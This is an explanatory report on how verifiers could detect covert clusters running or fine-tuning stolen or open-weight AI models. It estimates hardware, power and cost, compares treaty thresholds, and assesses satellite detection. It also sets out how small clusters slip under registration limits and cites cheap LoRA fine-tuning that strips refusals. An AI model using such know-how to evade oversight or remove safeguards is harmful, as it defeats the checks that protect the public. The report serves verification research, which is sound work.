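# Detecting covert clusters that run or fine-tune unauthorized AI models

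## What is a covert AI cluster, and why do stolen weights make small ones matter?

A covert AI cluster is a group of linked AI chips that its operator hides from the authority that monitors such hardware. The subject usually also includes declared chips secretly used for forbidden work, which raise much the same problem. Detecting both is part of the wider study of AI verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines verification, roughly, as one party's ability to vouch for what another is doing. Any international limit on AI development would depend on verification, because rival governments would not trust each other's claims.

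Most proposals for such limits check computing hardware, since data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. The Board's reasons for this choice are that advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power, that the machines supplying it take up space and can be counted by inspectors, and that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The argument that this hardware is hard to hide is much weaker when someone has copied another developer's finished model than when someone is building a new one from scratch.

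### What a thief can skip

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, computers process an enormous body of text or other data and gradually adjust the weights until the model has learned general patterns. This stage normally requires the largest data centers.

Developers then train the model further. In fine-tuning, they train it on a comparatively small amount of data, such as examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement-learning post-training, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Running the finished model to produce output is called inference and does not change the weights.

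Whoever holds a model's weights can run it. The weights may take up terabytes, but a person with unrestricted access can easily copy them, according to *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in May 2025. Sella Nevo, lead author of a report by the research organization RAND on securing AI models, told AI Frontiers that there was no way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers could not extract its weights.

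Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to pretrain it, and so avoids the giant building and the long, heavy use of electricity that outsiders might have noticed. The thief still has to run the model, and may want to train it further, perhaps to remove its refusals or fit it to a particular job. Both take far less hardware than pretraining.

People can also get powerful models without stealing them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained with very large amounts of computing by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. Nobody can now prevent people from running the models whose weights were published. Scher and his co-authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards advanced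 AI as an extinction risk, think it is still feasible to prevent large modifications. Whether weights were stolen or published, a verifier can only look for the hardware that uses them.

### Measuring computing and clusters

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, so a small cluster can complete a large run if it has enough time.

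The usual unit of cluster speed is the H100-equivalent, named after an AI chip made by Nvidia. Scher and colleagues define it as 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI work. A cluster of newer or older chips can be converted into H100-equivalents by dividing its combined speed by this figure.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a figure of about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so 100 of them draw about 0.1 megawatts (MW), 1,000 draw about 1 MW, and 10,000 draw about 10 MW. One megawatt would supply several hundred households. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. These figures are for H100-era hardware, and as chips improve, the same computing capacity fits into smaller facilities.

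### Where a stolen model could run, and who might run it

The most obvious place for a covert cluster is an undeclared site, such as a warehouse, basement, military base or shipping container. These sites are difficult for verifiers because they haven't been told where to look. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, 2026) discusses the possibility of a cluster on the seabed. It is unclear whether anyone could build one there large enough to train a frontier model, but someone with stolen weights does not need a cluster that large.

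Spare capacity in a declared data center presents the reverse problem, because inspectors know the building and may have counted the chips but don't know what work the chips are doing. The operator could run a stolen model at night, or on a small fraction of the machines, and describe the work as something else. Techniques for this problem don't address hidden sites. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to capture and timestamp all data entering and leaving a data center, so that the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. The method explicitly excludes undeclared hardware elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalog of 28 verification mechanisms, likewise has separate headings for covert projects and the use of declared chips.

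A thief could also rent AI chips from a cloud company. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that rely on tracing where chips have gone. Those checks would find nothing wrong, because every chip would be where the records place it. The cloud company is better placed to report a suspicious customer, since it knows who is paying and how much computing they use. The Board describes a scheme in which cloud companies would have to confirm that a customer had notified the authorities before granting access to large-scale computing. The scheme would initially apply only to large training runs, so a small job using stolen weights could fall outside it.

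The operator might be a state, a company or a criminal group. AI Frontiers, drawing on the RAND report, describes possible thieves ranging from hobby hackers to espionage services with more than 1,000 staff. The thief and the operator may be different, because stolen weights are easy to copy and pass on.

How much a verifier can see depends heavily on whether a state, a company or a criminal group runs the cluster. A state that hides its own cluster controls the police who might otherwise investigate it. Satellites need no permission from that state, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, but aircraft need access to its airspace and electricity monitoring needs its utilities to cooperate. A company that breaks the rules of a cooperative government is much more exposed. According to Scher and colleagues, such a government can require reports by law, go through chip distributors' sales records,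 interview technicians who build data centers, and send in law enforcement. It can use the same powers against a criminal group in its country, but such a group would probably rent machines or buy a few rather than put up a building, and it has no public business for an inspector to start from. If the company or group is in a country outside the agreement, the verifier may see nearly as little as it would against a hostile state.

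### One rulebook as an example

Whether an AI model is "unauthorized" depends on the rules in force. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 is a useful example because nearly all of its rules are specified in numbers. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as a deal between the United States and China that other countries would join later.

Under the draft, any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility, registered and monitored. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building are enough to exceed that threshold. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if fast connections link them or if they work on the same job. A separate limit on total memory is meant to stop people from spreading forbidden training across many small sets of chips. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the threshold.

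Training has separate compute limits. The last column below shows how long a cluster of exactly 16 H100s, the largest that could stay off the register, would take to reach each limit. Scher and colleagues give the times for 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and half the chips' peak speed. The middle time is scaled proportionally from theirs.

| Training limit in the draft | Total computing | Time on 16 H100s |
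|---|---|---|
| Runs above this need reporting and approval | 10²² FLOP | about 7 days |
| Ban on larger post-training runs | 10²³ FLOP | about 73 days |
| Ban on larger training runs of any kind | 10²⁴ FLOP | about 2 years |

Scher and colleagues defend the threshold of 16 chips partly by arguing that a two-year wait is impractical. That argument holds for someone training a model from scratch. For a thief with finished weights, the relevant limit is the one on post-training, which 16 chips would reach in about ten weeks if the model fits on them. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach it in a little over a day.

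The draft lets people keep running existing models. Controls on inference would, according to the draft, require more invasive measures. A hidden cluster of 17 H100-equivalents that only ran a stolen model would break the registration rule but no training limit. In a declared data center, running a stolen model could look like the permitted use of an old one.

As of late November 2026, no agreement of the kind MIRI proposes was in force, and nobody held the verifier's job that it describes. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist, and Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeated this in the proceedings version, published under the same title in July 2026. Washington and Beijing have agreed to much less. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on the subject, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"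 dialogue amid AI tensions*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing models before release and had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later that month he said that Presidents Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains that promise, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. None of these reported commitments caps training or requires anyone to register chips.

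### Why rare violations are hard to find

Even if somebody did hold it, any test the verifier used would make two kinds of mistake. An alarm gate at a shop door shows how they combine. On a given day, 2,000 people leave the shop, four of them with stolen goods. The gate sounds for three of the four, which is a detection rate of 75%. It also sounds for one in every hundred honest customers, or about 20 people, which is a false-alarm rate of 1%. The guard therefore stops about 23 people, of whom three are thieves.

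Most of the people the guard stops are honest, mainly because only four of the 2,000 people who leave are thieves. That share is called the base rate. Even a gate that caught all four thieves would stop five honest customers for each thief if its false-alarm rate stayed the same.

The search for hidden clusters has the same problem, which gets worse as the clusters shrink because more innocent buildings resemble them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range is probably too low, since it misses many corporate and Chinese facilities. A hypothetical test with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag at most about 13 innocent sites among the larger data centers, few enough to inspect, but between 100 and 300 on the longer list. A hidden cluster that draws 0.1 MW might not even look like a data center.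 It could pass for a mid-size commercial electricity customer, of which there are millions, and testing even one million of them would produce 10,000 false alarms. Nobody knows how many hidden clusters there are, either, whereas the shop has some idea of how much stock goes missing.

Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 to be relatively easy. They are unclear about clusters of 1,000, and they think detection may become quite difficult below 100, a range that includes their own registration threshold of 16. They also estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability by a factor of three each year, so a verifier who must find clusters of 10,000 today would have to find clusters of roughly 120 in four years. Theft can cause a similar drop immediately for anyone who obtains the weights.

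We therefore need to compare the smallest cluster that can do something useful with a stolen model to the smallest cluster a verifier can find.

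## How much hardware does it take to run or retrain a stolen model?

The hardware needed depends mostly on the model's size, which the companies with the most valuable models don't disclose. A large open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, can stand in for theirs. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral (2026) lists it at 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights file), of which 52 billion are active.

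Mistral Large 4 has two parameter counts because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of the network consists of many small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token (a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word). The next token may need different experts, so the chips have to hold all 1.05 trillion parameters in memory even though they calculate with only 52 billion at a time.

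### Memory sets the minimum

The memory needed to run a model is its number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, plus some working memory for each conversation. A parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, one byte at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit. The weights of Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits therefore take up about 1.05 terabytes (TB). An H100 has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so the weights fill a little more than 13 chips. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice an operator would use two servers, with 16 chips and 1,280 GB in total. Sixteen H100s is also the most that could stay unregistered under the MIRI draft.

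Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. The three versions of Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters (ABC Money, *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model*, 2026), take up 626 GB at 4 bits, 1.17 TB at 8 bits and 2.22 TB at 16 bits (eTeknix, *Amazon Reveal Ergo*). The excess is largest at 4 bits, probably because developers keep some sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. If Mistral Large 4's files exceed the prediction by a similar proportion at 8 bits, its weights take up about 1.1 TB and leave around 170 GB free on 16 H100s.

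The software uses that space to store intermediate results for every token in a conversation, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 kilobytes per token, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, and its design is unusually compact. At that rate, a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 0.6 GB. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a long task by itself using tools such as a web browser, may build up a history of 100,000 tokens, which takes 7 GB. If Mistral Large 4 were equally compact and 150 GB were available, 16 H100s could hold about 270 short conversations or 21 long agent sessions.

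An operator who accepts lower precision needs only one server. The 4-bit version of Ergo would nearly fill eight H100s, but it fits easily on eight H200s, a later version of the chip with the same arithmetic speed and 141 GB of memory. Mistral recommends a single server of eight H200s for the 8-bit version of its previous large model, which has 675 billion parameters.

A stolen model could also be larger than these. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 TB even at 4 bits. The cloud company Spheron lists 32 H100s as the smallest documented H100 setup for it. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to *Kimi K3*, a page by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware. That recommendation suits a company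 with many customers, and a covert operator with few users could ignore it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts (kW) per chip, slightly more than Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 1 kW. Sixteen chips therefore draw about 20 kW, roughly as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars. Buying the 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Renting them would cost $14,000 to $21,000 a month at the rates of $1.17 to $1.78 per chip-hour used in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*.

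### How many users or agents a cluster can serve

Generating one token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. For Mistral Large 4 this comes to about 10¹¹ FLOP. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would therefore produce about 9,500 tokens a second.

No real cluster gets near that, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Operators reduce the wait by processing many conversations together, so that the chip fetches a set of weights once and uses it for all of them. This works less well for a mixture-of-experts model on a few chips, because the conversations use different experts and each expert handles only a few of them at a time. The usual remedy, described in Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), is to spread the experts over several servers so that each chip holds only some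 of them. Each chip then has more memory for conversations, and each expert handles more of them at once.

Spreading a model's experts over more chips can greatly increase the number of tokens each chip generates. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by LMSYS, the group behind the widely used model-running program SGLang, reports a test of DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. With the experts spread over 72 of the chips, each eight-chip server generated 22,282 tokens a second, 5.2 times as many as when the same software ran the model in separate groups of 16 chips. A group of 16 would therefore generate about 8,600 tokens a second in total. The test conditions were favorable, because LMSYS measured generation separately from reading users' prompts and arranged the experts to suit the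 test data.

SemiAnalysis got much lower figures for DeepSeek-R1, a model of the same size, when it required fast replies. Its test used prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. When each user received 30 tokens a second, one H100 handled 116 tokens a second, counting both prompts and answers. At 50 tokens a second per user, it handled 74. The highest throughput at any per-user speed was 1,376 tokens a second.

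DeepSeek's own service shows what a skilled operator can achieve at scale. On one day in early 2025, it processed 608 billion tokens of input and generated 168 billion of output, at 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). It used an average of about 1,800 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with the same arithmetic speed, so each chip was serving about 50 conversations at a time. More than half of the input matched text that the service had already processed and stored, which reduced the computation needed.

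The table converts these results to Mistral Large 4 by scaling them down in proportion to its larger number of active parameters. The low column uses SemiAnalysis's figure for fast replies. The high column uses figures from DeepSeek's service for the two larger clusters and from LMSYS's 16-chip group for the smallest, at about 20 tokens a second per conversation.

| H100-equivalents | Simultaneous conversations, low estimate | Simultaneous conversations, high estimate |
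|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 300 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,600 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 36,000 |

The low and high estimates for each of the larger clusters differ by a factor of more than 100, even though the number of chips is the same. The low column is for long prompts and fast answers, while the high column is for slower answers, a lot of repeated input and very good engineering. A small covert group would probably fall between the two. Lambda, another cloud company, ran Kimi K3 on 16 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips with a fairly simple setup and served 32 requests at once, each at about nine tokens a second. Kimi K3 has twice as many active parameters as Mistral Large 4, but the B200 is also more than twice as fast as the H100.

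A reasonable guess is therefore that 16 chips can handle tens of simultaneous conversations. People chatting with a model spend most of their time reading and typing, so the same chips might serve several hundred of them. Agents work almost continuously and build up long histories, so 16 chips might support only about 20. That is far too few for a commercial service, but it might be enough for a criminal group that wanted agents to look for security flaws day and night. An operator who didn't mind slow answers could run more agents.

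Measuring clusters in H100-equivalents can understate their inference capacity. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits on China, has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 96 GB of memory. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that a server with eight H20s running DeepSeek-R1 processed 16,500 input tokens and generated 5,700 output tokens per second. Those eight chips count as 1.2 H100-equivalents, yet they generated more than eight H100s did in LMSYS's ordinary 16-chip groups. If the MIRI draft's registration threshold were based on speed alone, an operator could keep more than 100 H20s without registering them. The draft also limits total memory, and 14 H20s would exceed that limit.

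### Fine-tuning

Training takes more compute per token than inference because the software also has to calculate how each parameter should change. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a common rule for estimating the total, which is 6 FLOP × parameters × tokens. Two of the six FLOP are for running the model forward and four are for calculating the changes. For a mixture-of-experts model, the rule uses active parameters.

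Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2, shows how much pretraining a thief avoids. It has 32 billion active parameters, and its developers pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). The rule gives about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 in a training run typically completes around 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or 40% of its 16-bit peak. At that speed the pretraining would take 2.1 million chip-hours, or almost 15 years on 16 chips.

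Fine-tuning can take hundreds of thousands of times less compute. Ten million tokens is enough for several thousand long examples, and training Mistral Large 4 on them would take about 3×10¹⁸ FLOP, or eight minutes on 16 H100s. A billion tokens would take about 14 hours. These times assume ideal conditions, and a small cluster with slow connections between its servers might need several times as long.

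The MIRI draft's ban on post-training begins at 10²³ FLOP, enough to train Mistral Large 4 on about 320 billion tokens. At 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, one H100 would need 2.5×10⁸ seconds, or 69,000 hours, to do this much computation. It would take 181 days on 16 chips, 29 days on 100 and 3 days on 1,000. Scher and colleagues assume faster 8-bit computation, which would cut the time on 16 chips to 73 days, but they call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". An operator with 16 chips would therefore reach the limit in two and a half to six months, provided the chips could train the model at all.

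Hardware that is only just large enough to run a stolen model can't retrain it with ordinary methods, because training needs much more memory than inference. For each parameter, the usual training software stores the weight, the change it has just calculated, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past changes, which together take about 16 bytes. Mistral Large 4 would need about 17 TB, the memory of 210 H100s, not counting the memory for the text being processed.

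Adapter methods remove most of this requirement. The best known is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). The operator freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights with 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, or 51 million numbers, LoRA adds two thin tables, one 7,168 by 16 and the other 16 by 7,168, whose product has the same shape as the original. The software trains only the 229,000 numbers in the thin tables, less than half a percent of the total, and needs the extra memory only for those. Hu and colleagues cut the memory for training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

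LoRA reduces arithmetic much less than it reduces memory. It avoids only about a third of the arithmetic, because the software still has to run the whole model forward and pass the corrections back through it. Memory matters more to a thief, because it determines whether 16 or 32 chips are enough or the job needs more than 200.

For small jobs, adapters don't seem to produce much weaker results than full fine-tuning, which makes a verifier's task harder. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that LoRA adapters did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and in reinforcement learning. They fell behind when there was more data than the adapter had room to absorb, so an operator who wanted to teach a model a very large body of new material would still need the bigger cluster.

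Removing a model's refusals is one of the smallest retraining jobs. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did it with one chip and less than $200. Afterwards the model refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests. Refusals may be harder to remove from newer models, but even a hundred times the cost would be small for anyone who owned 16 H100s. Mistral Large 4 has about 15 times as many parameters to hold in memory as Llama 2 70B, but it needs less arithmetic per token because fewer parameters are active.

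Some safeguards disappear without any training. Mistral says its new model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests in tests, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news report. But the company warns that the protections on its own servers don't come with the downloaded weights. A stolen model would likewise lack any separate software its developer used to screen requests and answers.

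### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning post-training usually takes more compute, partly because the model has to generate its own training material by attempting each problem many times. Generating these attempts is ordinary inference.

The DeepSeek-V3 figures give a rough idea of how the time divides between generating attempts and training on them. In LMSYS's 16-chip groups, one H100 generated about 540 tokens a second. The same chip could train on about 1,800 tokens a second by the 6 FLOP rule. If the operator trained once on every token, generation would take about three-quarters of the time, or about two-fifths in the more efficient 96-chip arrangement. Inference also needs far less data traffic between chips than training does, as Scher and Thiergart point out, so an operator could generate the attempts on loosely connected machines.

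DeepSeek used about 147,000 chip-hours to develop its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from DeepSeek-V3, according to its paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). It ran 512 H800 chips for 198 hours to train an experimental version and for about 80 hours to train the final one, and used another 5,000 chip-hours to prepare data. At $2 per chip-hour, the total would have cost $294,000, excluding the much larger cost of DeepSeek-V3 itself.

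Later projects used more computing on smaller models. The ScaleRL study, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), used more than 400,000 chip-hours in total to measure how results improve with computing. Its longest run trained a model with only 8 billion parameters for 100,000 chip-hours on GB200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Performance rose quickly at first and then leveled off toward a ceiling, so an operator with little hardware might get much of the benefit from a short run.

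Prime Intellect, a US company that develops open models, released INTELLECT-3 in November 2025. It has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The company took another developer's pretrained model and trained it further with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on 512 H200s over two months. If the chips ran continuously, this took about 740,000 chip-hours, five times as many as DeepSeek-R1, although INTELLECT-3 is less than one-sixth the size.

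The next table shows how long these jobs would take on clusters of different sizes. The times are approximate because published chip-hours don't transfer exactly to a different cluster. The 16-chip column also assumes that the model and everything needed to train it would fit in memory, which is impossible for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 without adapters or other shortcuts.

| Job | H100-hours | On 16 chips (about 20 kW) | On 100 chips (about 0.1 MW) | On 1,000 chips (about 1 MW) |
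|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Mistral Large 4 on 1 billion tokens | 220 | 14 hours | 2 hours | 13 minutes |
| Any training run of 10²³ FLOP | 69,000 | 181 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| Post-training of DeepSeek-R1 | 147,000 | 13 months | 61 days | 6 days |
| Longest ScaleRL run | about 250,000 | 21 months | 3.5 months | 10 days |
| Post-training of INTELLECT-3 | up to 740,000 | 5 years | 10 months | 1 month |
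| Pretraining of Kimi K2 | 2.1 million | 15 years | 2.4 years | 3 months |

Post-training can require a lot of compute. The largest developers have used far more than any of the projects in the table. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning at a scale comparable to pretraining, using its cluster of 200,000 chips, which is far too large to fit in a basement.

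A thief may have no reason to repeat the developer's reinforcement learning, because the stolen weights already contain its results. A bigger post-training budget therefore makes the stolen model more valuable without making it much harder to run. Removing the model's refusals, or fine-tuning it for a narrow task on a few thousand examples, takes hours or days on 16 chips.

Someone who wanted to improve the model's general ability would need more hardware. Mistral gave Large 4 three more weeks of reinforcement learning after its preview version, and says that this improved its coding, its defensive cybersecurity skills and the efficiency of its reasoning. If, for illustration, the company used the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, a thief with 100 would need seven months to do the same, and a thief with 16 would need more than three and a half years. By then, other developers would probably have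 released something better. An operator trying to keep up with the leading companies therefore needs at least hundreds of chips, and perhaps many thousands, unless it can also steal the next model.

### Newer chips and smaller models

Newer chips reduce the size of the facility needed to run a model. According to Hyperstack, which rents out such machines, Kimi K3 needs 32 H100s but only eight B300s, a 2025 Nvidia chip with 288 GB of memory. One server with eight B300s draws about 15 kW, while 32 H100s draw nearly 40 kW. The reduction is smaller in H100-equivalents, from 32 to about 20, because each B300 is also faster than an H100.

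The number of users each chip can serve has risen by more than the official speeds suggest. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. In SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200*, which uses a later version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, one B200 handled 3,449 tokens a second at 50 tokens a second per user. An H100 running DeepSeek-R1 handled 74 tokens a second at the same speed per user, with prompts and answers of the same length. The chip explains only part of this gap of more than 40 times, because the B200 also used 4-bit weights rather than 8-bit ones and most likely better-tuned software, and the models are different.

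Other comparisons need similar caution. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* gives 8,117 tokens a second for a GB200 and 70 for an H200. But the H200 figure is the same at all three user speeds compared, which suggests that it comes from a single and possibly poor setup. The differences among recent chips are more believable because they are based on many more tests. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* ranks the GB300 first at 8,047 tokens a second, about twice the 3,976 it gives for the B200, a chip of the same generation.

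Better software helps owners of old chips too. vLLM (2025), the team behind another popular program for running models, reported 2,200 tokens a second per H200 on DeepSeek models in December 2025, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests. An operator who had hidden a cluster a year earlier could have served almost 50% more users by installing an update.

Moonshot's largest model grew from 1 trillion parameters in July 2025 to 2.8 trillion a year later, which outweighed the memory savings from 4-bit weights. Developers have also released small models that took a lot of computing to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1, yet its weights are only about 60 GB and it runs on a single H100.

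## Can satellites and thermal cameras find a small cluster?

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat. A single H100 can run gpt-oss-120B and gives off about 1 kW, as much as a small electric heater, which ordinary ventilation can remove. A cluster of 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW, and its chips would soon overheat without powerful cooling. Most of the cooling equipment is on the roof or beside the building because it has to release the heat into the outside air, so people searching for AI data centers from above look mainly for that equipment.

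An ordinary satellite camera records reflected sunlight and can show this equipment. A thermal camera records infrared radiation from warm surfaces, so it can also show whether the equipment is running. Most published evidence comes from ordinary images of sites hundreds of times larger than a thief would need.

### How analysts find and measure large data centers

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public catalog of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* explains how staff find and research each site and estimate its size.

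They usually start with company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases rather than images. For example, they first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. Once they knew the county, they searched satellite images of it for freshly cleared land and found large buildings that matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft data centers they noticed while looking for one of Meta's in the same business park.

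Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment (usually rectangular units with fans on top), a row of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI's staff then look for building and air-quality permits, which often list the generators and their capacity.

Analysts estimate how much power a site uses by counting its cooling units and measuring their fans. They have compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, so they can predict a unit's cooling capacity from its type, size and fans. At a Google data center in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a total capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW.

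Some of this heat comes from lighting and power supplies, so they reduce the cooling figure slightly to get the computers' power alone. They then multiply that result by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for most others, to get the whole site's maximum power.

Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But it had adjusted its model to fit some of those figures, so the comparison isn't an independent test. Epoch AI also says that 80% of its estimates of computer power should be within a factor of 1.4, so a site that it puts at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's staff mistook air-cooled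 condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The catalog's first version, released in November 2025, covered about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. By September 2026, the catalog covered an estimated 44% of global AI computing at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The latest estimate, for November 6, is 45%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows exactly how much AI computing exists.

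The other 55% isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI puts the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. The 45% also doesn't show how well satellites can search, since in most cases somebody had already written about the site. The operator of a covert cluster won't issue a press release and will avoid applying for permits if it can. Epoch AI now lists 96 sites averaging about 200 MW, or 2,000 times the power of a cluster of 100 H100s, and says it may be missing many data centers below 100 MW.

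*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) is more explicit about this limit. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's catalog, studied two large sites in detail. One was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its builder announced on April 21, 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations. The steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

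The Ajman images were useful because the analyst knew where to look and because construction changed a large area of ground. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Smaller data centers may occupy part of an existing building and show none of the usual features. Someone who puts 100 chips in an existing building doesn't need to clear land or pour foundations.

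Image resolution also matters. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 meters wide, so a 12-meter shipping container covers less than a third of one pixel. The Federation of American Scientists puts the minimum for recognizing data center equipment at 50 centimeters per pixel, and Epoch AI prefers 30 centimeters or better for counting fans. A typical chiller fan is less than a meter across, so it spans about three pixels at 30 centimeters per pixel.

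Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Imaging a country the size of China once would cost about $140 million at the lowest price, though images at that price may not be detailed enough. A large government could afford that, but recognizing a small cluster in the images would be harder.

### Cooling equipment at 10, 1 and 0.1 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the cooling equipment that clusters of different sizes need with the equipment on ordinary buildings. The percentages in the table come from a survey they cite, which the US government conducted on commercial buildings in 2018.

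| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Cooling towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 square meters, 3% of the rest |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Two to six air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers | Packaged air-conditioning units: 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

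Cooling towers remove heat by evaporating water and are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs a row of them but fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. Koopmanschap and Barten call this anomalous, because cooling towers usually serve much larger buildings.

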